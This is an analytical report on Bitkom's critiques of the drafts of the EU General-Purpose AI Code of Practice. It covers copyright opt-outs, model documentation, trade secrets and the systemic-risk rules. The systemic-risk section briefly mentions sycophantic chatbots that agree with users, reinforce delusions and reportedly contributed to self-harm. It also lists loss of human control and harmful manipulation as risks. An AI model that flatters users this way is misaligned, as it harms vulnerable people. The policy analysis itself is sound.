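# Bitkom's critiques of the EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice drafts

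## Bitkom, the AI Act and the drafting of the Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. These models can perform many tasks and be built into many products; the ones behind ChatGPT are the best-known example. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, after three public drafts, as a practical way to comply with the EU's AI Act. During the drafting, Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, lobbied for a Code that kept to what the Act requires.

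### The association

Bitkom had 2,286 member companies at the end of 2024, according to its first transparency report, *Transparenzbericht 2025* (2025). More than 1,300 were mid-sized firms and about 750 were start-ups. Nearly all the global technology companies were also members. Of the members, 82.7% had their headquarters in Germany, 8.1% elsewhere in Europe and 6.3% in the United States.

Those shares are based on the number of companies, and fees are less evenly spread. Membership fees brought in about €15.6 million of Bitkom's €18.3 million total income in 2024, and the 100 largest payers (under 5% of the membership) covered nearly half of the fees. The presidium, the association's top body, included the heads of Microsoft's German business and of Aleph Alpha, a German model developer, alongside managers from SAP, Bosch and Deutsche Telekom. Bitkom therefore represents some companies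 that build models and far more that buy or adapt them. In the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister, *Bitkom e.V.*, 2025), the association declared just under €5 million in lobbying expenditure for 2024 and the equivalent of 25 full-time lobbying staff.

Members' representatives in more than 100 committees and working groups prepare Bitkom's positions. They seek consensus first and vote if they can't reach it, with one vote for each full member regardless of its size or fee. If fewer than 10% object, Bitkom adopts the position without mentioning the dissent. If between 10% and 33% object, it notes the dissent in a footnote. If more object, the proposal fails, though the presidium can make the final decision. A Bitkom paper without such a footnote is therefore a fairly strong sign that those who took part agreed, though members as different as a car supplier and a model developer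 may still have wanted different things.

### What the Act requires

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. They bind the provider, meaning the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. Under Article 53 every provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested it, and hand this over on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these companies;
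- give firms that build the model into their own products the information they need to understand what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rightsholders who have opted out of automated analysis of their works;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

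The word "adequate" is too vague to guide a compliance department. Article 56 addresses this by requiring the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The AI Office may invite all providers and the national authorities to help draft the codes, while industry, academia, civil society and independent experts "may support the process", as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) summarised the provision. A trade association such as Bitkom belongs to the supporting group, so it has a right to comment if the AI Office allows it, but it has no veto.

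Signing is voluntary, but providers can rely on a code to show compliance until harmonised standards appear. Grass, who heads the German economics ministry's AI division, explained this use of a code for the ministry in *Status Update*. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, likewise describe the Code as an aid to compliance while outside bodies develop the technical standards. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

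### Who wrote the drafts

The AI Office organised the work and appointed independent experts, many of them academics, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. These experts wrote the drafts. About 1,000 participants, including providers, trade associations, researchers and civil-society groups, sent written comments and attended meetings between drafts.

| Date | Text |
|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
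| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 10 July 2025 | Final Code |

The Act had set 2 May 2025 as the deadline for a code. The drafters missed it by ten weeks, which left providers 23 days between the final text and the start of their legal duties. Bitkom asked for a grace period.

Commenters disagreed about how demanding the Code should be. CAIDP, a civil-society group, wanted the first draft to go further, with mandatory disclosure of how providers select and collect data and with risk assessments before deployment for all general-purpose models. BDI, the federation of German industry, of which Bitkom is a member, criticized the third draft's reporting and compliance burdens as highly demanding and costly in *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Neither paper is evidence of what Bitkom thought, but they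 show the range of pressure on the drafters.

### Bitkom's record

Bitkom's own public record on the Code is short. On 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft, it opened an entry in the lobby register (Lobbyregister) titled *Konkretisierung des AI Acts auf EU-Ebene* (2024), roughly "making the AI Act concrete at EU level". The entry lists the Code under Article 56, the Commission's guidelines and the technical standards among the subjects of Bitkom's lobbying, but includes no position paper. The wording now online dates from June 2026, so the original may have differed.

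The most specific account of what Bitkom wanted from the drafts is one paragraph in its transparency report, covering its work in 2024. In it, Bitkom asked for flexibility in how providers assess, evaluate and mitigate risks. It wanted the Code to build on existing industry practice and standards without locking in particular technical solutions, and to leave a way to bring in new ones. It also wanted a balance between providers' transparency duties and the protection of their intellectual property and trade secrets. These demands are mostly about method, so the Code could meet all of them and still impose a duty on providers that the Act does not contain.

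Bitkom then issued a joint letter with other European associations in April 2025 and, in June, a paper on simplifying the whole Act, *AI Act Simplification*. None of the paper's 13 footnotes records a minority, so by Bitkom's own rules any opposition should have been below 10%. The paper covers the Code's timing and who counts as a provider, but very little of the Code's contents. When the Code was published on 10 July 2025, Bitkom (2025) called the final text simpler and closer to the Act than the first drafts in a press release, but still had objections.

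No Bitkom submission on the first, second or third draft has been found. Bitkom may have sent comments to the AI Office without publishing them. In its June paper, it mentions its own feedback on the Commission's guidelines, and that feedback has not been found either. The lobby register contains unsigned papers on the Code, such as *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. Both discuss the drafts in detail and ask for cuts, but nothing in either text identifies Bitkom as the author, so their views cannot be attributed to Bitkom.

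The record shows Bitkom's general position from 2024 onwards and its specific objections to the final text, but not which measures it criticised in which draft.

### The joint letter

The letter, *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*, was sent to the Commission and the member states about the third draft. The copy on the Czech industry confederation's website lists 15 signatories, including Bitkom and its counterparts from France, Spain, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Ireland and elsewhere. *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, an Agence Europe news report from the week of publication, gives the number as 12. Three associations may have signed late, but neither text explains the difference.

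The associations began by arguing that general-purpose models are the foundation of the AI boom and that Europe must not miss the economic benefits. They cited the Draghi report on European competitiveness and the AI Action Summit to argue that decisions being made now about AI governance would shape Europe's prospects for years or decades. They considered an innovation-friendly legal framework as important as the Commission's planned programme of support for AI, because the programme's benefits would dissipate without proportionate rules.

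They called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient". They acknowledged that the drafters had added some flexibility and clarification, but argued that the requirements and reporting obligations were still heavy and complicated. These conflicted with the Commission's promise to simplify regulation, they said, and risked adding further complexity to a fast-moving supply chain. They said the Code had to stay aligned with the Act's "carefully crafted balance" between innovation and safeguards. They also asked for urgent action on the legal uncertainty facing companies that fine-tune or modify models. Finally, they offered to help and called for a proportionate final text.

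The letter provides little evidence of overreach. The associations did not name a single article, commitment or measure. They wrote mostly about burden, but the legislators may have chosen to impose burdensome duties. Their only legal argument was an appeal to the Act's balance, and they did not explain the reasoning behind it.

### Did the drafters overreach?

The letter's argument can be made much stronger. The European Parliament and the member states negotiated the Act for more than two years, and the rules on general-purpose models were among the last points they settled. What they left out was part of the bargain. The AI Office appointed the experts who drafted the Code, voters cannot remove them, and no parliament voted on their text, so they had no mandate to reopen that bargain. If they add a duty, companies face an obligation that has not gone through the legislative process.

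Making the Code voluntary does not help much, because a company that doesn't sign must still show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission will have the Code to refer to when it judges what is adequate, so measures written for signatories can become the standard for everyone.

Others in the industry made the charge more directly than Bitkom did. The Czech confederation SP ČR, which also signed the letter, acknowledged improvements in the third draft but found that it still contained elements that "are not present in the AI Act or expand upon it" (SP ČR 2025). *AI Act Code of Practice*, an anonymous German paper in the lobby register, was the bluntest. It said that the drafts included measures that had no legal basis and contradicted what the legislators had agreed, and that the Act's balance was in danger of being lost.

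The text of Article 56 counts against this. The legislators provided for a code to cover the Act's general duties and listed what it should address, including the types and sources of systemic risk and the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing them, documentation included. They also expected the code to set out commitments or measures and, where appropriate, performance indicators. On this reading, they intended the code to be more specific than the Act. A code that merely repeated the Act would not have helped a provider judge whether its cybersecurity was adequate.

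Some industry statements support the reply. The *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) from eco, the German internet association, lists specifying the provisions for providers as one of the Code's two purposes. Bitkom's simplification paper cites a 2024 Bitkom survey which found that 69% of companies in Germany need help in dealing with the AI Act. Companies that want help want detail, or at least enough detail to know when they have done enough.

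The reply is limited, however, because Article 56 lets the drafters specify the duties in Articles 53 and 55, not improve AI policy in general. Providers sign the Code to show that they meet those duties, and a measure that corresponds to none of them does not help them do so. The Act also requires the measures on systemic risk to be proportionate. The length and detail of a draft therefore do not show whether it goes beyond the Act. The question for each disputed measure is whether it restates a duty in the Act, reasonably specifies one, or adds a new one.

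The Act requires a copyright policy. A template for the technical documentation specifies how to keep records that the Act already requires, as long as its fields follow the Act's list reasonably closely. CAIDP's proposal to require risk assessments for all general-purpose models would have been new, because the legislators limited that duty to models with systemic risk. Many of the disputes are harder to settle, often because the support for a measure comes from a recital. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, and they can help interpret a duty but can't create one.

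### Companies that fine-tune models

The one concrete complaint in the joint letter concerned fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. The worry was that an insurer fine-tuning a model on its claims files, for example, would count as the provider of a general-purpose model and take on the duties of the company that built it.

Bitkom expanded on this point in June 2025, arguing that the Act did not make clear enough how its rules apply to companies that modify models, and that the uncertainty was deterring firms from investing. It proposed that a company that modifies a model should become a provider only when the changes are substantial and result in a new model with general-purpose capabilities. It wanted this written into the Act itself, through a refined recital and additions to Article 53, because it doubted that Commission guidelines alone would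 reassure companies.

This complaint is about the Act, and redrafting the Code could not have settled it, because the Act determines who counts as a provider and the Code sets out what providers should do. Bitkom was also asking here for a more precise rule than the legislators had written, which is somewhat at odds with any suggestion that added detail is a fault in itself.

The AI Office opened a consultation in April 2025 on draft guidelines that covered the duties of downstream companies, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Model Guidelines* (2025). The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* in July, shortly after the Code. Under these guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality,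 capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original, or 10^24 operations for a model trained with 3 × 10^24. An insurer training a model on its claims files will use far less. If a company does exceed the threshold, and the model has no systemic risk, its duties cover only the modification, so it has to document only its own changes and new training data.

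The Commission's guidelines gave Bitkom most of the substance of what it had asked for, since ordinary adaptation of a model to a particular business stays outside the rules. But Bitkom did not get the amendment to the Act, and the guidelines give only the Commission's interpretation of the law, which does not bind the courts. They also rely on computing power, which Bitkom had accepted as a useful first filter for identifying general-purpose models but not as a durable measure on its own.

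## Copyright and transparency: the rules for all general-purpose models

In a November 2023 position paper, published while the EU institutions were negotiating the final text of the AI Act, Bitkom (2023) argued that copyright rules did not belong in the Act because it was a law on product safety and market entry. The Commission's 2021 proposal and the Council's 2022 position had contained no copyright rules. The European Parliament added them in June 2023, and Bitkom complained that nobody had assessed their impact.

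Parliament wanted developers of generative models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their copyrighted training data. Bitkom called this infeasible because copyright does not protect everything online, its scope differs between countries, and no provider can check every item in every country. It also opposed an official template because it doubted that the office in charge would have the resources or technical knowledge. As a fallback, it proposed that each provider publish a report on how it respects rightsholders' opt-outs, without having to reveal trade secrets.

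The legislators rejected most of this. *Article 53(1)(c)* of the EU AI Act requires every provider to have a copyright policy that covers opt-outs, and *Article 53(1)(d)* requires the public summary, on a template from the AI Office. The summary covers all training content, whether or not copyright protects it, so providers at least do not have to work out which items are protected. According to *Recital 107*, it should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The copyright policy must cover models sold in the EU wherever the training took place, as *Recital 106* explains.

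The Code's copyright chapter deals only with the policy. The summary, which Bitkom had fought hardest, is the subject of the separate template.

### How an opt-out works

The text and data mining exception, in Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive, allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for automated analysis. Rightsholders can opt out by reserving this right, and for online content the reservation should be machine-readable. Companies then need a licence to mine the work. Scientific research has its own exception, which rightsholders cannot opt out of. Bitkom and the Code's drafters both assume that training a model counts as mining. In 2026, Bitkom wrote about *Like Company v. Google*, a case on this question that was then pending before the EU's Court of Justice.

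Suppose a newspaper wants to appear in search results but does not want its articles used as training data. It adds a rule to its website's robots.txt file that bars GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, from every page, and it does not restrict the search engines' crawlers. GPTBot requests this file first and, because of the rule, does not copy any articles. A crawler could ignore the file and download everything, but its operator would then be copying outside the text and data mining exception.

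The newspaper has to know the crawler's name to write such a rule. The rule also applies only to the newspaper's website, so GPTBot may still find a copy of the article reposted elsewhere or in an archive that another organisation compiled. Several disputes over the Code were about these gaps.

### The copyright measures, draft by draft

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, of December 2024, contained eleven copyright measures, each with performance indicators. The drafters cut the measures to six and dropped the separate indicators in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, then cut the measures to five in the final copyright chapter.

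| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs other than robots.txt | "best efforts" to comply | "best efforts", for agreed or widely used protocols | "identify and comply with" agreed or standardised protocols |
| Third-party datasets | "copyright due diligence" | "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | no specific commitment |
| Summary of the copyright policy | "commit to making publicly available" | "encouraged" to publish | "encouraged" to publish |
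| Complaints | about "unauthorised use of their specific works" | about breaches of the Code | about breaches of the Code, with a duty to act on them |

**Opt-outs.** All three versions required signatories to use crawlers that follow robots.txt. For other signals, such as metadata attached to an image, the final version is firmer because it drops the words "best efforts", but it covers fewer of them. A protocol counts only if a standards organisation has adopted it, or if it is state of the art, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed in talks at EU level. Article 53 of the Act already includes the duty to respect opt-outs, and this measure specifies it. The measure may ask for less than copyright law, since rightsholders keep the right to opt out "in any appropriate manner", and a signatory that follows the Code can still infringe. Bitkom described robots.txt in 2023 as relatively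 easy to implement and already widely used, and no objection from it to this measure is on record.

The drafters retreated furthest on third-party datasets. Under the second draft, a provider acquiring a private dataset would have had to seek assurances about its copyright status and check whether they were plausible. Without sufficient assurances, especially for public datasets, it would have had to examine the dataset's description and random samples. The March 2025 draft only required reasonable efforts to find out whether whoever crawled the material had followed robots.txt, and the July version dropped that requirement too.

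The original check had a reasonable basis in the Act. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with all of copyright law, and a provider that trains on someone else's crawl copies works just as much as one that runs its own crawler. Recital 108 rules out a work-by-work assessment by the AI Office, but the second draft did not ask providers for one. The sampling was arguably more than a small company could manage, which is an objection about proportionality.

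Bitkom welcomed the deletion in its press release of 10 July 2025, saying that it improved legal certainty because providers were in principle exempt from responsibility when they used third-party data. This overstates the exemption, because the final chapter expressly states that copyright law still applies to content that third parties have crawled and signatories use for training. The Code no longer requires providers to take a specific step for this content, but rightsholders can still sue them.

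The second draft did go beyond the Act by committing providers to publish their copyright policy. Article 53(1)(c) requires a provider to "put in place" a policy, and the Act requires publication only in the next point, which covers the training summary. The drafters changed the commitment to an encouragement in March 2025 and left it that way.

Signatories must still publish information about their crawlers and how they respect opt-outs. The final Code also requires a way to notify rightsholders automatically of changes, which the third draft gave only as an example. Such disclosure is easier to defend as spelling out what the Act already requires, because a newspaper cannot bar GPTBot by name without knowing its name. It also resembles the report Bitkom offered as a fallback in 2023. There is no record of Bitkom's view on either publication measure during the drafting.

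Article 53 contains no complaints procedure, but the Code requires one. This is a new duty, though a modest one. Companies arguably need to hear from rightsholders to run a working copyright policy, but that is a reason to recommend a procedure rather than require one. The duty also became broader after the second draft, because the later texts dropped the exemption for small and medium-sized companies.

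In July 2025 Bitkom criticised the Code for adding bureaucracy, citing documentation duties for rightsholders' complaints as its example. The final complaints measure contains no such duty. It requires signatories to name a contact, let rightsholders complain electronically, and deal with complaints diligently, fairly and reasonably quickly. They need not act on a complaint that is clearly unfounded or that repeats one they have already answered from the same rightsholder. Bitkom may have had indirect effects in mind. Another measure requires signatories to describe their whole copyright policy in a single document, which would include the complaints procedure, and a cautious company will keep records to prove that it acted diligently. The better objection was that the Act does not mention complaints.

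**Outputs.** The drafters also wanted to stop models from reproducing the works they had trained on. They began with "best efforts" to prevent overfitting, which is when a model learns its training data so closely that it can repeat them. The final text requires "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against infringing reproduction, and a ban on infringing uses in the provider's terms. (For open-source models, a warning in the documentation is enough.)

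The Act's history gives critics some support on this point. Parliament's 2023 amendments included safeguards against generating unlawful content, but Article 53 has no equivalent. The drafters could answer that a copyright compliance policy has to cover outputs if the provider can be liable for them. How far providers are liable is unsettled, so this measure is harder to classify than the others. Bitkom's 2025 press release did not mention the measure.

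### The rightsholders' case

Rightsholders thought the drafters asked for too little. In March 2025 the Swedish group Rättighetsalliansen wrote in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* that the drafters had "further diluted" the copyright measures, lowered the requirements for AI companies and restricted complaints.

The group worried most about pirate sites. The second draft would have had providers take reasonable measures to avoid "widely known" piracy websites, but the third limited this to sites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area had recognised as piracy sites. Because court cases are slow and there are many pirate sites, the group feared that AI companies could collect practically every book, film and game without paying, using sites that no court had yet dealt with.

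This is the reverse of the argument that the Code overreaches. The legislators required providers to have a policy for complying with all of copyright law, and made the Code a way to show that they have one. If signing up to a weaker set of measures is enough, the drafters have reduced the duty without a vote, which departs from what the legislators agreed as much as adding to the duty would.

The final text only partly met the Swedish group's objections. Signatories now commit to exclude pirate sites that a court or authority has recognised as such, where the third draft had asked only for "reasonable efforts", but they still need not exclude a site before that recognition. Complaints remain limited to breaches of the Code, so a novelist whose book reached a model through a third-party dataset would struggle to name the commitment that the provider had broken.

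The group's fear is partly overstated. The weaker measures make violations harder to prevent and discover, but they do not make piracy legal, because the mining exception covers only works to which the company has lawful access, and complying with the Code is no defence to an infringement claim. The rightsholders have the better argument on datasets, because the Code gives no specific guidance on this large source of training material, which the Act's duty covers.

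### The Model Documentation Form

*Annex XI* of the EU AI Act lists the technical documentation that providers must keep for the authorities, and *Annex XII* lists the information they must give to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own products. Both lists are minimums ("at least the following"), so the Code can add fields without contradicting the Act. The lists are still the best guide to what the legislators intended.

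The second draft asked for much more than Annex XI of the AI Act requires. In addition to energy consumption, which the annex covers, the draft asked for carbon emissions, the energy mix, and the owners and locations of the hardware. Annex XI also requires providers to explain how they obtained their data, to which the draft added the names of organisations that manage data workers and the number and locations of those workers.

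Nearly all of this was gone by the third draft, in which the European Commission published the first version of the Model Documentation Form. One deletion is hard to reconcile with Article 53(1)(a) of the Act, which lists "the results of its evaluation" as part of the documentation. The third draft's Form covered evaluation details only for models with systemic risk. The final Form has no field for them, and the drafters moved the requirements for models with systemic risk to the safety chapter.

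Other changes between March and July mostly lightened the work:

- Providers need only name the models that theirs builds on. The third draft also asked for those models' documentation, or a link to it.
- They no longer have to say which of their products supplied user data.
- They keep old versions for ten years after the model's release; the third draft had counted from its withdrawal from the market.
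- They may record the information in another format, whereas the third draft prescribed a document with a set title.

The final text is stricter than the third draft in one respect. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to answer a downstream provider's request for necessary further information within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional. The third draft required an answer "in a timely manner".

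The table shows the main items where the final *Model Documentation Form* differs from the annexes or gives some recipients more detail than others.

| Item | In the annexes? | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the model's authenticity | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models it builds on | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other released assets, such as code or data | No | Yes | No | Yes |
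| Number of parameters | XI and XII | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Technical means of integration | XI and XII | No | No | Yes |
| Amount of data | XI | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Training time | XI | Days | Range | No |
| Computation used in training | XI | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Computation used in running the model | Not by name | Yes | Yes | No |

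All three recipients can see the model's architecture, intended uses and acceptable use policy, the types and sources of its data, and how the provider cleaned and processed that data. Only the authorities can see the reasons for design choices, how the provider obtained and selected the data, how it checked for unsuitable data and bias, and how much energy training used. Hardware and software requirements go only to downstream providers. The public has no right to see the Form, although the Code encourages signatories to consider publishing parts of it.

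The Form adds little to what the annexes require. Information about the underlying models helps a company understand what it is buying, and the drafters explained the figure for running the model as a substitute for its energy consumption, which Annex XI does require. Elsewhere the Form provides less than the annexes. For instance, Annex XII entitles downstream providers to the "number of parameters", but the Form gives them only a range. A charge of overreach fits the second draft's documentation list much better than the final Form.

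### Trade secrets

Bitkom warned in November 2023 that the proposed copyright duties risked exposing trade secrets and proprietary information, and it drafted an exemption for both. In its account of its 2024 lobbying, it again asked for a balance between transparency and companies' secrets. The concern is real, because a competitor could avoid much expensive experimentation if it knew how a company selected its data, in what proportions it mixed them and why it made its main design choices.

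But the 2023 argument was about publication, and it is much weaker against a form that the provider keeps in its own files. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of any request and may ask only for what is strictly necessary, including when it asks on behalf of national authorities. Article 78 of the Act requires recipients to protect trade secrets. The most sensitive fields do not go to downstream providers, some of which may be competitors.

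The remaining risk is a leak from the authorities. Bitkom raised this risk in a 2026 paper about a different proposal, under which the EU's intellectual property office would check whether a model had trained on a particular work. It argued that information given to an official body instead of the public would still be exposed to cyberattacks and requests for access to documents. The same would be true of information given to the AI Office. Yet in the same paper, Bitkom cited the authorities' power to request the full technical documentation as one way rightsholders could already have their complaints investigated.

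### Bitkom's defence of the rules in 2026

That paper, Bitkom's *Update on AI & Copyright*, called the training-data summary proportionate, although in 2023 Bitkom had wanted to delete both the summary and the template. It said that keeping the requirement "remains essential" because rightsholders need the summary to judge whether a provider has used their works. It also described the template's contents approvingly: categories of sources, approximate amounts of data, the main websites crawled and the steps taken to respect opt-outs, without disclosure of full datasets.

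By then the alternatives were less attractive to Bitkom's members. Some rightsholders wanted an itemised account of all copyrighted training content. A report in the European Parliament called for courts to presume that a developer had used a work unless the developer could prove otherwise, and a French proposal would have made this presumption impossible to rebut if a provider broke the transparency rules. Others proposed compulsory payments. Bitkom answered that the existing rules had applied only since August 2025 and that it was too early to judge whether they worked. It said full disclosure faced the same obstacles as during the negotiations on the Code, since providers cannot itemise some third-party datasets and disclosure could reveal trade secrets or weaken security.

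Bitkom also defended the text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. In its June 2026 reply to the Commission's review of the directive, it opposed any amendment to the article and any compulsory payments (*Call for Evidence on the Copyright DSM Directive*, 2026). It acknowledged that companies and rightsholders were still unsure what counts as a valid machine-readable opt-out, and called robots.txt the most scalable and widely adopted solution. It cited a 2024 survey that found the file on almost 84% of the websites measured.

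The Code leaves room for other solutions, and the Commission held a consultation on which ones signatories should recognise. Bitkom replied in January with *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026), which assessed seven and found fault with all of them. Websites and publishers often strip metadata, so an opt-out embedded in an image can be lost. A central registry can fail, and without identity checks anyone could register someone else's work. Bitkom concluded that all seven solutions were in very limited use. It put the use of one web protocol, TDMRep, below 3% and said that another method had fewer than 50 signed images.

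Under the Code, a protocol without the backing of a standards organisation counts only if rightsholders have widely adopted it. If Bitkom is right about usage, most of these methods would fail that test, and signatories could rely on robots.txt alone. Many of Bitkom's technical criticisms are sound, but the usage figures are weaker evidence, because rightsholders have little reason to adopt a signal that crawlers are free to ignore. Bitkom conceded in its *Update* that robots.txt was not designed for generative AI and can only allow or refuse access. Robots.txt also cannot protect a copy of a work on a site that the rightsholder does not control, which is the problem that several of the rejected methods try to solve.

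Bitkom ended the *Update* by asking policymakers to ensure that the Act's transparency requirements "do not exceed what was agreed in the Code of Practice". The Code cannot impose that limit, because legislators can still require more than it contains.

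## Systemic risk: the rules for the most capable models

Providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties under Article 55 of the Act, including testing and cybersecurity. The broadest duty, in Article 55(1)(b), is to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources".

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by three features. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", the Act's term for abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

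A model that could help an amateur produce a dangerous pathogen easily fits this definition, but it is much harder to tell whether one that gives slightly slanted answers about elections does. Damage to democracy is presumably harm to society, but the Act does not specify how much damage is significant or how to measure it.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how signatories should meet these duties. A company can sign its Safety and Security chapter without signing the other two, as xAI did.

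### Which models the rules cover

According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a model comes under these rules if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Code's drafters assumed that only a few companies would have such models, so the rules will affect most of Bitkom's members only as customers.

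In its June 2025 paper, Bitkom argued that any threshold based on computing power would soon be out of date. It wanted the systemic-risk threshold reviewed every six months and the threshold for general-purpose models at least once a year. In the long term, it wanted tests of dangerous capabilities to supplement or replace the threshold, once evaluation methods had matured. Its examples were the development of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and advanced autonomy. It also wanted the benchmarks updated regularly, because a test that every new model passes no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones.

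The long-term proposal fits the Act well, because the legal criterion is already capability and computing power is only a stand-in for it. But a company can estimate computing power before training begins, while it can't test capabilities until the model is at least partly trained. Article 55 also covers risks that arise during development, so a capability test alone would come too late for some of them. Using both measures would avoid this problem.

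The six-month review is harder to reconcile with Bitkom's usual demand for legal certainty. Preparing and training a large model can take longer than six months, so a company might start below the threshold and finish above it without changing its plans.

### The search for unlisted risks

In the final Code, Bitkom objected most to "open-ended risk identification", the duty to look for systemic risks beyond those the Code names. In its July 2025 press release, Bitkom called this duty "verschärft" (tightened) and described it as a continuous search for any conceivable risk a model might cause. Susanne Dehmel, a member of its management, added that risks to fundamental rights and society were ambiguously defined and that there were often hardly any established methods for identifying and assessing them. She said these problems together created new legal uncertainty for European providers.

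Under the final text, a signatory proceeds as follows:

1. It always assesses four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. It compiles a list of other risks that could stem from the model and be systemic. It must consider five types, which are the five kinds of harm in the Act's definition, and draw on incident reports, research and information from the AI Office.
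3. It examines the nature and sources of each listed risk and decides which are systemic. The three features in Article 3(65) are the essential ones, but speed and irreversibility also matter.
4. It develops scenarios for how each identified risk could materialise, then gathers evidence, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm.
5. It goes ahead with the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce them and assess them again.

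Suppose a provider's chatbot agrees with whatever its users say. The provider would list the risk of reinforcing delusions, because public mental health is one of the examples that a signatory must draw upon in the second step. It might find reports of users who had become ill after weeks of conversation. It would then have to decide whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, which is difficult because much weaker models can flatter people too. If it decides that the risk is not, it drops the risk before the detailed analysis. The search for risks therefore starts wide, but Bitkom's description leaves out the demanding filter that follows.

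The final text tightened the duty set out in the March 2025 draft. That draft, published by the European Commission, had the same four headings for mandatory assessment, in slightly different words. Providers had to add other systemic risks only where they could reasonably foresee that the model would pose them, taking the appendices into account "as appropriate". The relevant appendix listed risks "for potential consideration". The final text replaced this condition with a procedure that every signatory must follow and describe in its report to the AI Office. It also added public mental health and concentration of power to the examples.

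The word "continuously" is only partly right. Samwald and colleagues require the full procedure before release, and again when the provider has reason to think its safety case no longer holds. For a provider's most capable models, an update is also due every six months, unless the model is unchanged, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it is no riskier than a model already found safe. Between these points the provider must keep monitoring the model, but with lighter tests. The six-month interval is a sign that the drafters tightened the rules, since they had announced in the notes to the March draft that they had dropped a fixed six-month cycle of re-evaluation.

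Much of the vagueness Dehmel criticised comes from the Act itself. The Act uses the phrases "fundamental rights" and "the society as a whole", and Article 55 covers "possible systemic risks" without limiting them to a list. A provider that refuses to sign the Code still has to work out what these terms mean, with less guidance.

The Code adds some uncertainty of its own. Its examples include "non-human welfare", which Article 3(65) does not mention and which fits awkwardly under harm to society. It also requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods for modelling and estimating every identified risk, and defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. Bitkom's complaint is strongest here, because a company can find out roughly where that forefront is for cyberattacks but may not be able to for damage to democratic processes.

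The drafters made some allowance for the problem by permitting qualitative estimates, such as a rating of "moderate". For risks outside the four specified ones, providers can also use other acceptance criteria where measurable risk levels are unsuitable. These options make the work feasible, but a provider still cannot be sure that the AI Office will accept its judgement.

On the other side of the debate, seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act as rapporteurs or shadow rapporteurs wrote to the Commission to object that the March draft asked for too little. According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they were alarmed that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". CAIDP, a civil-society group, called the same change unacceptable and contrary to the text and intent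 of Article 56(4).

"Entirely voluntary" was an exaggeration, because the draft still required providers to assess other systemic risks that they could reasonably foresee. Seven negotiators cannot settle what a law means, but their letter makes it hard to argue that the final Code's broader search for risks went against the deal legislators had reached, since they had helped negotiate it.

An open search can also catch dangers that the drafters of a fixed list didn't know about, since new models can do things that nobody expected of the old ones. Torchio and Goodger considered the duty particularly relevant because of reports that conversations with sycophantic chatbots had led some users to delusions and even self-harm. None of the four specified risks clearly covers these harms, and the March draft's examples did not include mental health. Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the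 GPAI CoP*, an analysis for the Centre for European Policy, argued for regular reassessment because AI develops quickly and "risks can arise unexpectedly".

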